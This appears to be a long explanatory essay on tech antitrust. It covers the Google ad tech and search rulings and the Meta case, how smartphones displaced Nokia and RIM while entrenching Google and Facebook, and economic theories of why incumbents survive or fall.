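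Google had also written auction rules in its own favour. "First Look" gave its exchange the first chance to buy an ad space. "Last Look" let it see the best competing bid before bidding, and "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for others.

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that ran DFP's final auction, and perhaps sell the rest of DFP later. It argued that only a sale would give competitors the confidence to invest, and that supervising Google's conduct would turn the court into a "central planner". According to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), the department also warned that without a sale Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". Google replied that its exchange handled 55 million requests a second and had to keep working.

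Brinkema rejected all the proposed sales on 2 September 2026. Law360 reported her view of the decision in its headline, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Her reasons, according to Montoya's (2026) critical reading of the full opinion, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, were that a break-up would be complicated and a great deal of work for Google, that rules on conduct could achieve the same thing, and that courts do not normally order sales in tying cases. Nobody had committed to buying AdX. Digiday reported that Brinkema raised this problem during the trial, when she remarked that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. She had also observed that appeals would probably delay any sale for years while the market kept changing.

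The lack of a buyer is a weaker reason against a sale than it looks, since few companies will commit to a purchase before they can examine the business. The delay from appeals is a stronger reason, because a sale that takes effect in 2030 may help websites less than an order that takes effect now.

AI influenced this ruling too. Brinkema thought it might "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, although she accepted that it had made less difference there than in search. Montoya objects that she spared a monopolist because of competition that had hardly begun. Her reasoning is also odd because AI could shrink the whole market for display advertising, leaving websites with less to sell, without reducing Google's share of it.

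The order does change how the system works. DFP must deal with other exchanges on the same terms as AdX and share live data with them. Websites will no longer need AdX to reach the many small advertisers who buy through Google, and Google's buying tool must not favour Google's exchange. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance. The rules last six years, as Google proposed, rather than the fifteen the government wanted. Brinkema also refused most of the protections against retaliation and left out DV360, the tool large advertisers use.

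The Justice Department welcomed the order as substantial but left open the option of appealing (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Google has appealed.

### Does late enforcement fail?

American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360. The passage of time helped the defendant in each case. Meta could point to TikTok, which entered the United States six years after Facebook bought Instagram. Google could point to AI in one case and, in the other, to an advertising system so large and interconnected that a judge was afraid to break it up. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank with no enthusiasm for the suit against Meta, concedes in *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* that the FTC's market definition might have been plausible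 ten years earlier.

This is also a reason to doubt that waiting makes a merger easier to judge. By 2020 the FTC knew how successful Instagram had become, which nobody knew in 2012. But it had to argue about a market that had changed, and it was no closer to knowing what an independent Instagram would have done.

Even so, late enforcement partly succeeded. The government proved two monopolies more than a decade after the conduct began, but it failed to force the sale of a business. The two specialists in Hendrix's interview disagree about why. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, blames the judges for losing their nerve. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcer now at Princeton, puts more of the blame on the enforcers for concentrating on proving the violation and not hiring enough engineers to answer Google's claim that its systems were nearly impossible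 to separate. Kshirsagar's explanation fits the ad tech ruling better, since Brinkema was willing to find against Google but then accepted its account of the technical difficulty. His explanation also implies that enforcers could fix the problem, for example by hiring more engineers.

The Bazaarvoice case suggests that acting quickly helps, since the Justice Department won it within two years of the merger, before the market had changed much. But the company Bazaarvoice bought already had customers and prices, so the harm was much easier to prove than with Instagram.

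### Did the markets correct themselves?

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that usually supports business in court, says the FTC suffered "regulator's remorse" over Instagram and has spent six years on a case it deserved to lose. On a generous version of this view, the lawsuit was unnecessary because TikTok eroded a strong position without help from a court, as Easterbrook predicted in 1984 that competitors would.

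TikTok is good evidence that Meta's position was not permanent. It won more than 170 million monthly American users within seven years and forced Meta to redesign both of its main apps. Anyone who argued in 2012 that network effects would protect Facebook indefinitely was wrong.

But the correction was slow and partly due to luck. If Meta did have a monopoly from 2011, users and advertisers lived with it for most of a decade. The challenger was TikTok, an app from the large Chinese company ByteDance that had a new way of choosing videos. In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, so American policy came close to removing the competitor whose presence won Meta the case. Boasberg also looked at competition for people's time, and did not rule on the separate question of whether advertisers have enough alternatives to Meta.

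Google's markets offer much less support for the self-correcting view. Search had a well-funded competitor in Microsoft's Bing throughout the period, yet a judge found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. In ad tech, the rules that favoured Google lasted for years, and according to Montoya the company tended to replace an unpopular policy with a new one that had a similar effect. The judges' belief that AI will succeed where Bing failed is a forecast, much like the FTC's expectation in 2010 that Apple would compete with AdMob. Montoya thinks it already looks wrong, because Google has built AI into search itself. Alphabet, Google's parent, gained 45% in value in the year after Mehta's ruling, ABC News reports. Investors evidently expect it to do well, but the share price cannot show how much of the expected profit comes from weak competition.

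### Did the lawsuits restrain the companies anyway?

Lynn called the remedies cowardly but still regards the cases as a victory because, in Lynn's view, years in court constrained Google and kept it from making a series of mergers that would have been very disruptive. People have long made a similar claim about Microsoft after its own trial.

This is plausible. A company on trial for monopolization knows that its emails and any large purchase could become evidence. But the claim is nearly impossible to test, because nobody keeps a list of deals that executives decided not to propose, and Lynn names none. There is also an obvious counterexample. In March 2025, after losing the search case and while awaiting a verdict on ad tech, Google agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, its largest purchase ever. The suits may have deterred Google from buying companies close to search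 and advertising, but not from expanding elsewhere.

The rulings against Google have more clearly strengthened private lawsuits, in which it could owe three times the damage it caused. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers have a trial scheduled in New York over the same advertising technology, and they are relying on the Justice Department's victory. They have asked the judge not to let Google postpone the trial while it appeals, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. If they win, Google will have to pay for some of its past conduct, which neither remedies ruling required. The Meta case can't help private plaintiffs in this way unless the FTC wins its appeal.

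## Which incumbents did the smartphone displace?

The smartphone displaced the companies that in 2007 led in handsets and phone operating systems (the basic software that runs a phone and its apps). By 2015 they had lost almost all their business in those markets. Google and Facebook, the leaders in search and social networking, became far larger over the same period.

### Handsets

In 2007 Nokia of Finland sold 49.4% of the world's smartphones, according to the research firm Gartner (2009). Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, sold 9.6% and Apple 2.7%. By 2015 the leaders were Samsung with 22.5%, Apple with 15.9% and Huawei with 7.3% (Gartner, 2016). Nokia had sold its phone business to Microsoft. In the last quarter of 2015, phones running Windows made up 1.1% of sales and phones running BlackBerry's own software made up 0.2%.

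The market grew so fast that a company could lose its position while selling more phones. Customers bought 122 million smartphones in 2007 and 1.42 billion in 2015. RIM sold 23 million BlackBerrys in 2008 and 34 million in 2012, but its market share fell from 16.6% to 5.0%. Its sales then fell to under 19 million in 2013 (Gartner, 2014).

Informed observers also failed to foresee the decline of Nokia and RIM, then the two largest smartphone makers. In 2010 a trade commentary, mobiForge's *FTC allows Google to purchase AdMob*, criticized the FTC's statement on the AdMob deal for focusing too much on Apple, which had only 14.4% of smartphone sales in 2009, and never mentioning Nokia or RIM. The FTC's focus proved right, because neither company mattered five years later. But the FTC also cited reports that several other firms were developing phone platforms to compete with Apple and Google,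 and none of those platforms lasted.

Nokia's smartphone operating system, Symbian, lost its value, but its factories, trusted brand, worldwide sales network and close ties to phone operators kept theirs, as Samsung's record shows. Samsung was also a long-established phone maker, and it went from 4.2% of smartphone sales in late 2008 to 20.7% in late 2015 by making phones that ran Google's Android.

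Several studies have looked inside Nokia for the reason it did not adapt in time. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, studied the years 2005 to 2010 and blamed fear. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they pressed their staff for quick results. Middle managers feared people inside the company, so they held back bad news, which led top managers to overrate Nokia's software. *The curse of agility*, a business history, adds that Nokia did respond to the smartphone, but that its big decisions towards the end made its position worse.

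The most important of these was the choice of a new operating system. In September 2010 Nokia hired Stephen Elop, the head of Microsoft's business software unit, as chief executive. The book *Operation Elop* recounts how Nokia announced in February 2011 that it would adopt Microsoft's Windows Phone as its main smartphone system. *Strategic decision-making at platform transitions* (Vuori and Tushman, 2024) finds that executives in this position think too much about how well their own firm would do on a platform and too little about whether the platform will succeed. Nokia would have been one Android manufacturer among many, but it could expect to be the most important maker of Windows phones.

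Android might not have saved Nokia either. The Taiwanese company HTC made the first Android phone and sold 4.3% of all smartphones in late 2008, slightly more than Samsung, but by 2015 it was no longer among the top five. LG and Sony also used Android and fell behind. Nokia's culture may explain why it was slow, but companies with quite different cultures, such as RIM and Microsoft, failed in the same years.

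### Operating systems

Gartner's figures for the fourth quarter of each year show how completely this market changed hands:

| System | 2007 | 2008 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbian (mainly Nokia) | 62.3% | 47.1% | 0.2% at most |
| Windows | 11.9% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| BlackBerry | 10.9% | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Apple | 5.2% | 10.7% | 17.7% |
| Android | None on sale | About 1.7% | 80.7% |

Microsoft's failure is the most surprising, because it dominated operating systems for personal computers and had been selling a phone version of Windows for years. It sold about as many copies of the phone version in late 2015 (4.4 million) as in late 2008 (4.7 million), while the smartphone market grew more than tenfold.

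Microsoft's PC business gave it little help on phones, because programs written for Windows PCs did not run on them. In 2010 Microsoft replaced its phone system with one that could not run the existing phone apps either, so it had to attract developers from scratch two years after Apple opened the App Store. This was difficult because developers write for the system with the most users, who in turn choose the one with the most apps. Microsoft also charged phone manufacturers for Windows until 2014, while Google gave Android away.

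Microsoft failed to carry its lead in PCs into smartphones, despite the money it spent. It built two phone operating systems, allied itself with Nokia and then bought Nokia's handset business, but its share of the smartphone market in those years never got far above 3%. By the end of 2016 it was 0.3%, according to Gartner (2017), and in October 2017 a Microsoft executive said that new features and hardware for Windows phones were no longer the focus. Unlike Nokia and RIM, which lost the market they were in, Microsoft kept its existing business, and Windows still ran most PCs.

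Apple reused more of what it already had. It adapted the iPhone's software from the system on its computers, which is why Gartner's 2009 table lists it as "Mac OS X". It also sold apps through the same accounts as its iTunes music shop, where millions of customers had already given their card details. Apple's share of phones understates how well it did. In 2013 the 200 top-earning apps made almost five times as much money on Apple's App Store as on Google's equivalent, according to *Apps, Ads, and Antitrust* (Breed and Bernick, 2014).

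The new market was also more concentrated than the old one. The two largest systems had 74% of sales in late 2007 and 98% in late 2015. The two companies that replaced Symbian have kept almost the whole market ever since, although people sometimes cite Symbian's fall as proof that leading positions in technology do not last.

### Search

Google's search engine, its advertisers and its data from past searches were as useful on a phone as on a PC. The risk to Google was that another company would control the phone and send searches elsewhere. The European Commission, which fined Google over Android in July 2018, says that Google saw this risk early and in 2005, two years before the iPhone, bought the start-up developing Android. That purchase probably mattered more than any the authorities reviewed. Android had no product on sale, and no reviewer in 2005 could have shown that buying it would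 reduce competition in search.

Google published Android's source code, so any manufacturer could use the basic system free of charge. But the code did not include the Play Store, Google's app shop, which accounted for more than 90% of the apps that people downloaded on Android. Buyers expected to find it on a new phone and could not lawfully download it themselves, so manufacturers told the Commission that they had to have it. To get a licence for it, they had to accept two main conditions:

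- They had to install Google's search app, and from 2012 its Chrome browser as well. Chrome also sent searches to Google.
- They could not sell a single device running a version of Android that Google had not approved, known as a fork.

The ban on forks affected even very large companies. Amazon had its own fork, Fire OS, and the Commission found evidence that Google's terms kept several big manufacturers from making devices that ran it. A successful fork could have come with a different search engine.

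Between 2011 and 2014 Google also paid some large manufacturers and phone operators to install no other search app on any of their Android devices. Because the condition covered every device, the offer was very hard to match. Suppose a manufacturer sells ten million phones and Google pays it $2 for each, or $20 million, as long as all of them carry only Google's search app. If the manufacturer lets a rival onto one million of those phones, it loses the whole $20 million, so the rival would have to pay $20 a phone, ten times Google's rate.

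Apple did not license Android, so Google paid it to make Google the default search engine in the iPhone's browser. That payment had reached about $20 billion a year by 2022, according to evidence in the American search case. The arrangement also protected Google if Android failed, since, as the Commission points out, an Android owner who switched to an iPhone would probably keep using Google. In late 2015 Apple and Android phones made up 98% of smartphone sales, so Google had a place on nearly every new smartphone.

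Google's defenders and critics agree that Android helped Google get its own services onto phones. Breed and Bernick, lawyers who had represented AdMob and whose article Google paid for, write that an open platform was critical for distributing services such as search and maps on phones, which they see as a reason for Google to treat app developers well. The Commission sees the contracts as a way to "cement" a dominant position in search. Google told the Commission that it needed the bundle to earn back its investment in Android and the ban on forks to keep apps working on every phone. The Commission answered that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year, and that Google could have set technical standards for phones that carried its apps instead of forbidding forks.

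The courts have mostly sided with the Commission. In 2022 the EU's General Court overturned the finding on certain revenue-sharing payments and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice upheld the rest on 2 July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision. In the United States, a judge ruled against Google's default contracts in 2024.

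The effect of the contracts is harder to judge, because Google might have kept its lead simply by being better. The Commission's best evidence is that in 2016 Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices, which came with its search app and Chrome, but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. Some of the gap may reflect preference, since people who chose a Windows phone may have liked Microsoft's products more than most.

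Windows PCs came with Bing too, and most of their owners used Google anyway, so the evidence doesn't show that Google would have lost its lead without the contracts. It does suggest that a rival could have won a lot of searches if it had been the default on many phones. Bing was the default on Windows phones, but few people bought them.

### Social networking

Facebook had overtaken MySpace, the earlier leader, while most people still used social networks on PCs. Its position on phones looked weak when it prepared to go public. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed in February, disclosed that 425 million of its 845 million monthly users had used Facebook on a mobile device in December 2011. Facebook showed no advertisements on phones and earned no meaningful revenue from mobile use, while advertising supplied 85% of its total revenue. Facebook warned that its revenue might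 suffer if users moved from PCs to phones.

Advertisements on Facebook's PC site mostly sat in a column beside the news feed (the list of posts from friends and pages), and a phone screen had no room for a second column. In March 2012 Facebook began to put "sponsored stories" into the feed on phones, as The Fonecast's *Increased mobile use could decrease Facebook's ad revenue* reported. These were posts about a friend's interaction with a brand, which the brand paid Facebook to show more widely. Users scrolled past them like other posts, so the format fitted a small screen. In August Facebook also replaced its slow iPhone app, built largely from web pages, with one written for the phone.

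In January 2014 Facebook published results that show how quickly this worked. The last two rows below come from multiplying its advertising revenue by the mobile share:

| | Last quarter of 2012 | Last quarter of 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising revenue | $1.33 billion | $2.34 billion |
| Share from mobile | 23% | 53% |
| Mobile advertising | About $310 million | About $1.24 billion |
| Other advertising | About $1.02 billion | About $1.10 billion |

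Mobile advertising supplied about nine-tenths of the year's growth. It passed half of Facebook's advertising revenue less than two years after the company showed its first mobile advertisement, and by early 2014 it had reached 59%.

Facebook had to invent a new format for phones, but it already had the audience, advertisers and data it needed. Its users' friends were on the service whichever device they used, and its data about people worked just as well for choosing what to show them on a phone.

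Facebook built its mobile advertising business itself and bought Instagram and WhatsApp, the apps most likely to draw its users away. According to NewsNation's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*, the two apps helped Facebook to move its business from desktop computers to phones and to stay popular with younger people. They did help Facebook keep people's attention, but they brought in little revenue in these years. Instagram only began testing advertisements in the United States in late 2013 and WhatsApp carried none, so the revenue in the table came almost entirely from Facebook's own feed. Without the purchases, Facebook would still have made the move to phones, but with Instagram as a possible rival.

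Facebook never controlled the operating systems its mobile app ran on. In a 2012 filing, it warned that Apple or Google could change their systems in ways that hurt it. In 2013 it released Facebook Home, which took over the home screen of Android phones, but it attracted few users. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta's finance chief estimated that this would cost the company about $10 billion in 2022.

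### Services that the PC could not offer

Some of the largest new companies let people do things they could not do well on a PC. Uber, founded in 2009, depended on customers and drivers carrying a device that tracked their location. The incumbents in that market were taxi firms, and no computing company had a position there to defend. Investors valued Uber at about $80 billion when it went public in 2019. Google's investment arm had bought a small stake in 2013.

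Before the smartphone, phone operators sold text messages and Microsoft had one of the most popular messengers on PCs. WhatsApp, founded in 2009, avoided the usual difficulty of starting a network by using the phone numbers in a user's address book to show at once which friends had already joined. Operators lost income from texts but kept selling the data connections that WhatsApp needed. Microsoft retired its messenger in most countries in 2013 in favour of Skype, which it closed in 2025. In China, by contrast, the leader in PC messaging, Tencent, released a phone app called WeChat in 2011 and kept its lead.

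WhatsApp grew into a serious challenger before Facebook bought it, so the smartphone produced a large new messaging service but not a lasting independent rival. Short video also nearly came under an incumbent's control. Twitter bought Vine, an app for six-second videos, before its 2013 launch and shut it down a few years later. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, eventually succeeded in short video.

### Disruption or entrenchment?

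Taken layer by layer, the record looks like this:

| Layer | Leader before the shift | Useful assets it already had | How it tried to get in | Result by 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handsets | Nokia | Factories, brand, distribution | Built its own system, then allied with Microsoft | Displaced |
| Operating systems | Symbian on phones, Microsoft on PCs | Few for Nokia, mainly money for Microsoft | Microsoft built, allied and bought | Apple and Google took the market |
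| Search | Google | Search engine, advertisers, data | Bought and built Android, paid for defaults | Kept its lead |
| Social networking | Facebook | Friend networks, advertisers, data | Built feed advertising, bought rivals | Kept its lead and grew |
| Messaging | Phone operators, PC messengers | Customers | Microsoft bought Skype | New apps won, and Facebook bought the largest |
| Ride hailing | Taxi firms | Cars and drivers | Mostly did not | New companies won |

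The smartphone displaced incumbent handset makers without any help from governments, but it made incumbent search engines and social networks stronger. People who look at only one of these groups often draw a general rule about platform shifts from it.

Breed and Bernick present Facebook's rise in mobile advertising, from nothing in 2011 to $3.1 billion in 2013, as proof of how fast competition can upset a market. That is fair if the market is mobile advertising, because Facebook quickly grew far larger than the advertising networks that had worried the FTC in 2010. But Facebook was already the leading social network, and the same growth shows that it carried that lead onto phones. The article was less reliable about the rivals it named, calling Apple's iAd a significant competitor to AdMob less than two years before Apple announced that it would close the network.

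The Commission's finding that Google had more than 95% of the market for phone operating systems outside China has a similar weakness. The figure covers only systems that other manufacturers could license, which leaves out Apple's. That is sensible for describing a manufacturer's choice, since Apple does not license its software, but it would be misleading for describing a phone buyer's choice.

The companies that displaced Nokia and RIM were already established. Apple had sold computers since the 1970s, Samsung was already one of the largest phone makers, and Google led in search. Among the five largest smartphone makers of 2015, only Xiaomi, founded in 2010, was younger than the iPhone. In handsets and operating systems, the smartphone mostly replaced one set of large companies with another from neighbouring markets. This is good evidence that market leaders can be displaced, but it gives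 little reason to expect that start-ups will displace them.

In social networking, the answer also depends on the date. In 2015 Facebook was clearly stronger than it had been before the smartphone. Ten years later, Judge Boasberg wrote in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that it might once have made sense to treat social networking and social media as separate markets, but that this separation no longer held. Search has had no comparable change. Google led search before the smartphone and was still far ahead in 2025, even after chatbots had begun to answer some of the same questions.

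## What decides whether a new technology strengthens or displaces incumbents?

Nokia and Google both led their markets when the iPhone went on sale. The smartphone ruined Nokia's phone business and made Google much richer. Economists and management scholars had argued for decades about why some leaders survive a change of technology. Some theories concern whether an incumbent is willing to adopt the new technology, and others concern whether it can profit from it. People also dispute the role of the law, and some credit the American antitrust case against Microsoft with keeping the internet and the phone open to newer companies.

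### The profits an incumbent already has

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its current product and could earn 120 from a better one. The better product would add only 20 to its profit, while a newcomer with no existing profits would gain the full 120. If the product costs 50 to develop, only the newcomer will develop it. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist would be replacing its own profits.

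The idea comes from *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), which deals with inventions that make a product cheaper to produce. If a product costs $60 to make and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, a competitive industry charges $60 and sells 40 units. An outside inventor who cuts the production cost to $50 can charge the companies the whole $10 saving on each unit and collect $400.

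A monopolist would charge $80 before the invention, sell 20 units and earn $400. With the invention it would charge $75, sell 25 units and earn $625. Its profit rises by $225, a little over half of what the outside inventor would collect, because it sells fewer units and so benefits less from a saving on each one. If the invention cut the cost per unit to $10, the inventor would collect $2,025 and the monopolist would gain $1,625. The $400 difference is the profit the monopolist was already making.

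Arrow's result depends on a strict definition of monopoly, in which nobody else can enter the market or invent. Few technology companies are that safe. Suppose a rival would soon launch the better product anyway and cut the incumbent's old profits from 100 to 30. An incumbent that sees this coming has a good reason to launch first, because it would earn 120 instead of 30, a gain of 90.

The result is also less reliable for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, points out that a monopolist can often sell the old and new products side by side to different customers, which a newcomer cannot do. Competition is more likely to give the stronger incentive to innovate if rivalry over the old product was already intense and the new product makes the old one obsolete.

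BlackBerry Messenger is a good example of the replacement effect. RIM, which made the BlackBerry, launched the service in 2005, four years before WhatsApp existed, but for years offered it only on its own phones because it gave people a reason to buy them. Jim Balsillie, RIM's joint chief executive until January 2012, wanted to open messaging to other companies' phones, but the new chief executive dropped the plan. WhatsApp had no phones to sell and put its app on as many kinds of phone as it could. By the time BlackBerry Messenger reached the iPhone and Android in October 2013, WhatsApp had more than 300 million users, and the handset profits RIM had tried to protect were disappearing anyway.

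Apple made its own iPod music player unnecessary by releasing the iPhone, even though the iPod supplied about 40% of its revenue in 2006. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, expected phones to replace music players whether or not Apple made the phones, so he did not expect Apple to keep the iPod's profits. Incumbents are tempted to hold back new products that would replace their existing ones (the replacement effect), but managers who expect to lose the old business anyway can overcome that temptation.

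### Paying to keep a rival out

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist can have more to gain from a new technology than a newcomer does. Suppose an incumbent earns 120 alone, but only 50 if a start-up enters and also earns 50. The incumbent loses 70 if the start-up enters, while the start-up gains only 50. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 70 for a company that is worth 50 as a rival, which economists call pre-emption. The two can share the difference of 20, which comes entirely from avoiding competition.

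Gilbert and Newbery described a contest for a patent in which whoever spends the most on research is certain to win. In a later survey, Gilbert set out three conditions for the incumbent to win. The patent must block all competition except from the old technology, there must be no other way into the market, and the incumbent must already be a monopolist. This advantage also disappears if the new technology is good enough to drive the incumbent out of the market, because a start-up would then earn the full monopoly profit by itself and value the patent as highly as the incumbent does.

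One early objection was that research rarely has a certain winner. Jennifer Reinganum's model assumes that spending more on research only improves a firm's chances. The incumbent then has less reason to hurry, because it keeps its old profits until somebody succeeds, and the replacement effect returns. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) concluded that the incumbent would win the patent less than half the time, and that people need worry much less about lasting monopoly than Gilbert and Newbery had implied.

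Another objection is that owners can sell patents. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) argues that a newcomer that is better at research will therefore always win the race. It can afterwards sell its patent to the incumbent or buy the incumbent's. This is good for research, because the better researchers do it, but not for competition, because one firm ends up with the whole market either way. In the example above, the start-up would develop its product and then sell itself for between 50 and 70. An authority could prevent that outcome by blocking the sale.

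An incumbent can pre-empt one obvious challenger more easily than several start-ups. Suppose two start-ups enter, and the three companies earn 30 each. If the incumbent buys one, two companies are left and its profit rises from 30 to 50. That gain of 20 is less than the 30 the start-up could earn by staying independent, so the incumbent and the start-up cannot agree on a price. Buying both would raise the incumbent's profit by 90 at a cost of at least 60, but it is worthwhile only if no third start-up appears.

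In early 2012 Instagram was Facebook's one obvious challenger in photo sharing. A House committee published emails in 2020 in which Facebook's finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, whether the purpose of buying companies such as Instagram was to neutralise a potential competitor, hire talented people or improve Facebook's own products. Zuckerberg replied that it was to neutralise a competitor and improve the products. Less than an hour later he wrote again to say he had not meant that Facebook would buy companies to stop them from competing. The emails fit the theory, although they also support Facebook's claim that it wanted to build a better product.

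### Disruptive innovation

Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that companies can fail because they listen to their best customers. His main evidence came from the disk drive industry. Each new generation of smaller drives held less data than the last, so the leading manufacturers' customers did not want them. Newcomers sold them to makers of smaller computers instead, improved them, and eventually took the original customers too. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one.

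Christensen called such products disruptive. By his definition, they start out worse by mainstream customers' standards but are cheaper, simpler or more convenient, and they win people whom the leaders neglect. A sustaining innovation is a better product for the customers the leaders already serve, and Christensen expected the leaders to win when firms competed to offer one.

The iPhone was a hard test for this theory. In 2007 Christensen predicted that Apple would not succeed with it, because it was an expensive improvement on phones that strong companies already made and would defend. In 2015 he and two co-authors argued that the iPhone was a sustaining innovation among phones but disrupted the laptop as people's main way of getting online. That makes sense, since early smartphones were poor computers and many of their buyers had never owned a PC. But this explanation came eight years after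 the prediction, and a forecaster who can classify the same product in two ways can't learn much from the theory until the outcome is known.

Other critics have doubted the evidence for Christensen's theory. The historian Jill Lepore argued in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that he had chosen cases that suited it, and that several of the disk-drive companies he described as losers had done well in the long run. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 of the examples in Christensen's books and found that only seven matched all the main parts of the theory. The theory is useful as a warning that a leader's best customers may be a poor guide to a new technology, but officials can't use it to predict which leaders will fall.

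### What a new product needs besides the invention

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why companies that invent a product often make little money from it. Part of the answer was complementary assets, Teece's term for the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as distribution, customers, factories and after-sales service. If rivals can easily copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to copy. One of Teece's examples was the British company EMI, which pioneered the medical CT scanner in the 1970s but lost the market to competitors such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced equipment for American hospitals. For an app, the complementary assets that matter most are usually users, data and advertisers.

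In 2013 Snapchat introduced Stories, which let users post photos and videos that vanish after a day, and turned down an offer of about $3 billion from Facebook. In August 2016 Instagram, which Facebook owned, copied the feature. By April 2017 more than 200 million people a day were using Instagram's version, compared with about 166 million a day using Snapchat at all. Snapchat had the better idea first, but Facebook already had Instagram's audience and its own advertisers.

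Complementary assets protect an incumbent only if newcomers cannot get them elsewhere. On phones, Apple and Google distributed other companies' apps, and WhatsApp found its users' friends in their address books. WhatsApp could therefore be one of the largest messaging services in the world with only about 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it. The assets also have to suit the new technology. Nokia's operating system had tied customers and developers to the company, but it did not suit the new smartphones.

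### When the old business gets in the way

IBM dominated large business computers when the personal computer arrived, and Microsoft dominated PC software when the internet spread. Both companies saw what was happening early enough, spent heavily, and did well at first. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines why they nevertheless gave up their strong positions in the new business. The paper rejects the usual explanation that their managers were complacent, and suggests that people who give it often judge the managers by whether the company survived or declined.

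One explanation for why incumbents can struggle with a new technology is that a company's divisions have to share some assets, even when each needs something different from them. Reputation is the main example. IBM set up an independent PC division that bought parts from outside suppliers and moved fast. By 1984 the division had revenue of more than $4 billion, and on its own it would have been the third-largest computer company in the world. But the customers who bought IBM's large computers also bought its PCs, and they took faults in the PCs as a sign that IBM's quality was slipping in general. IBM's salespeople also complained, because many PCs were sold through shops such as Sears and earned them no commission.

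IBM's top managers settled the conflict by bringing the PC division back under the normal rules. By January 1985, another division controlled sales through shops. New models then needed approval from the rest of the company, and they arrived late and at high prices. Partly to suit its large-computer business, IBM replaced its best-selling PC with a design that other manufacturers could not freely copy. Those manufacturers responded by agreeing on a standard of their own, and IBM lost control of the market it had created.

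Microsoft ran into similar trouble with its web browser, Internet Explorer. To beat the leading browser, Netscape, the browser team needed a product that ran on every computer, including old versions of Windows and Apple's Macintosh. The Windows team wanted it to run only on the latest Windows, to give people a reason to upgrade. Microsoft also wanted America Online (AOL), then the largest American internet provider, to distribute its browser. In return, AOL demanded a place on the Windows desktop, which Microsoft had reserved for its own online service, MSN. Microsoft agreed, and many of MSN's staff left over the next year.

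After winning the browser contest, Microsoft put Internet Explorer under the managers of Windows. This protected Windows and Office, which Bresnahan and colleagues describe as the two largest profit streams ever created, so they do not call it a mistake. But it left search, social networking and much of the smartphone market to others. This conflict between old and new businesses differs from the replacement effect. At IBM it began while its PCs were taking few sales from its large computers, because both businesses used the same name and sales force.

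Office on tablets is a later example. Apple introduced the iPad in 2010, and millions of its owners would have liked to use Word and Excel on it. But Microsoft was promoting Windows tablets, and Office was one of the best reasons to buy one. Microsoft did not release Office for the iPad until March 2014, after a new chief executive had taken over.

The three economists studied only IBM and Microsoft, which they chose partly because the records are good, and nobody can know whether an independent browser business would have earned more than Microsoft's choice did. They also note that both companies succeeded in other markets that did not conflict with their existing businesses, as Microsoft did in video games. Phones were much less of a threat to Google's search business, because an extra phone user usually meant extra searches. That is probably one reason Google could pursue both search and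 phones.

### Challengers from other markets

The theories so far mostly compare an incumbent with a start-up, but Nokia lost to large companies from other markets. Hemphill calls such a challenger a disruptive incumbent and explains its advantage by combining Arrow's and Joseph Schumpeter's ideas. Schumpeter, an economist, thought that large companies with market power were often the best innovators because they had money, skilled people and time to plan. An established company that enters another company's market has all of these, and it also has the advantage Arrow described, because it has no profits there to replace.

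An incumbent may be willing to enter a new market at a loss if doing so increases demand for what it already sells. Google gained when smartphones got cheaper, because more people searched and saw its advertisements. It could therefore give Android away, while a start-up with nothing else to sell would have had to charge for an operating system. Competition from Android also led Apple to adopt larger screens in 2014, after years of resisting them while they sold well on Android phones.

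Large challengers often fail, though. Microsoft spent heavily on its Bing search engine from 2009 onwards, and ten years later Bing had about 25% of American searches, while Google's share held steady at just over 60%. Google's social network, Google+, frightened Facebook into paying more attention to reliability, but few people used it. In 2015 Google led Amazon by 54% to 46% as the place where Americans started looking for products, and by 2018 Amazon led by the same margin. Money and skill weren't enough to beat a leader when the challenger couldn't match its users, data or sellers.

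Hemphill suggests that authorities should go easier on a large company that is "punching up", or using its strength in one market to attack a powerful leader in another. But smaller companies get hurt. Google's promotion of its own shopping results may have helped it against Amazon, but it also took traffic from specialised shopping sites. Hemphill concedes this and warns that large companies may also decide to leave one another alone. Google's payments to Apple fit that warning. Apple had the money and the devices to launch a search engine, and the judge in the American search case found in 2024 that the payments reduced its incentive to do so.

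### Did the Microsoft case open the door?

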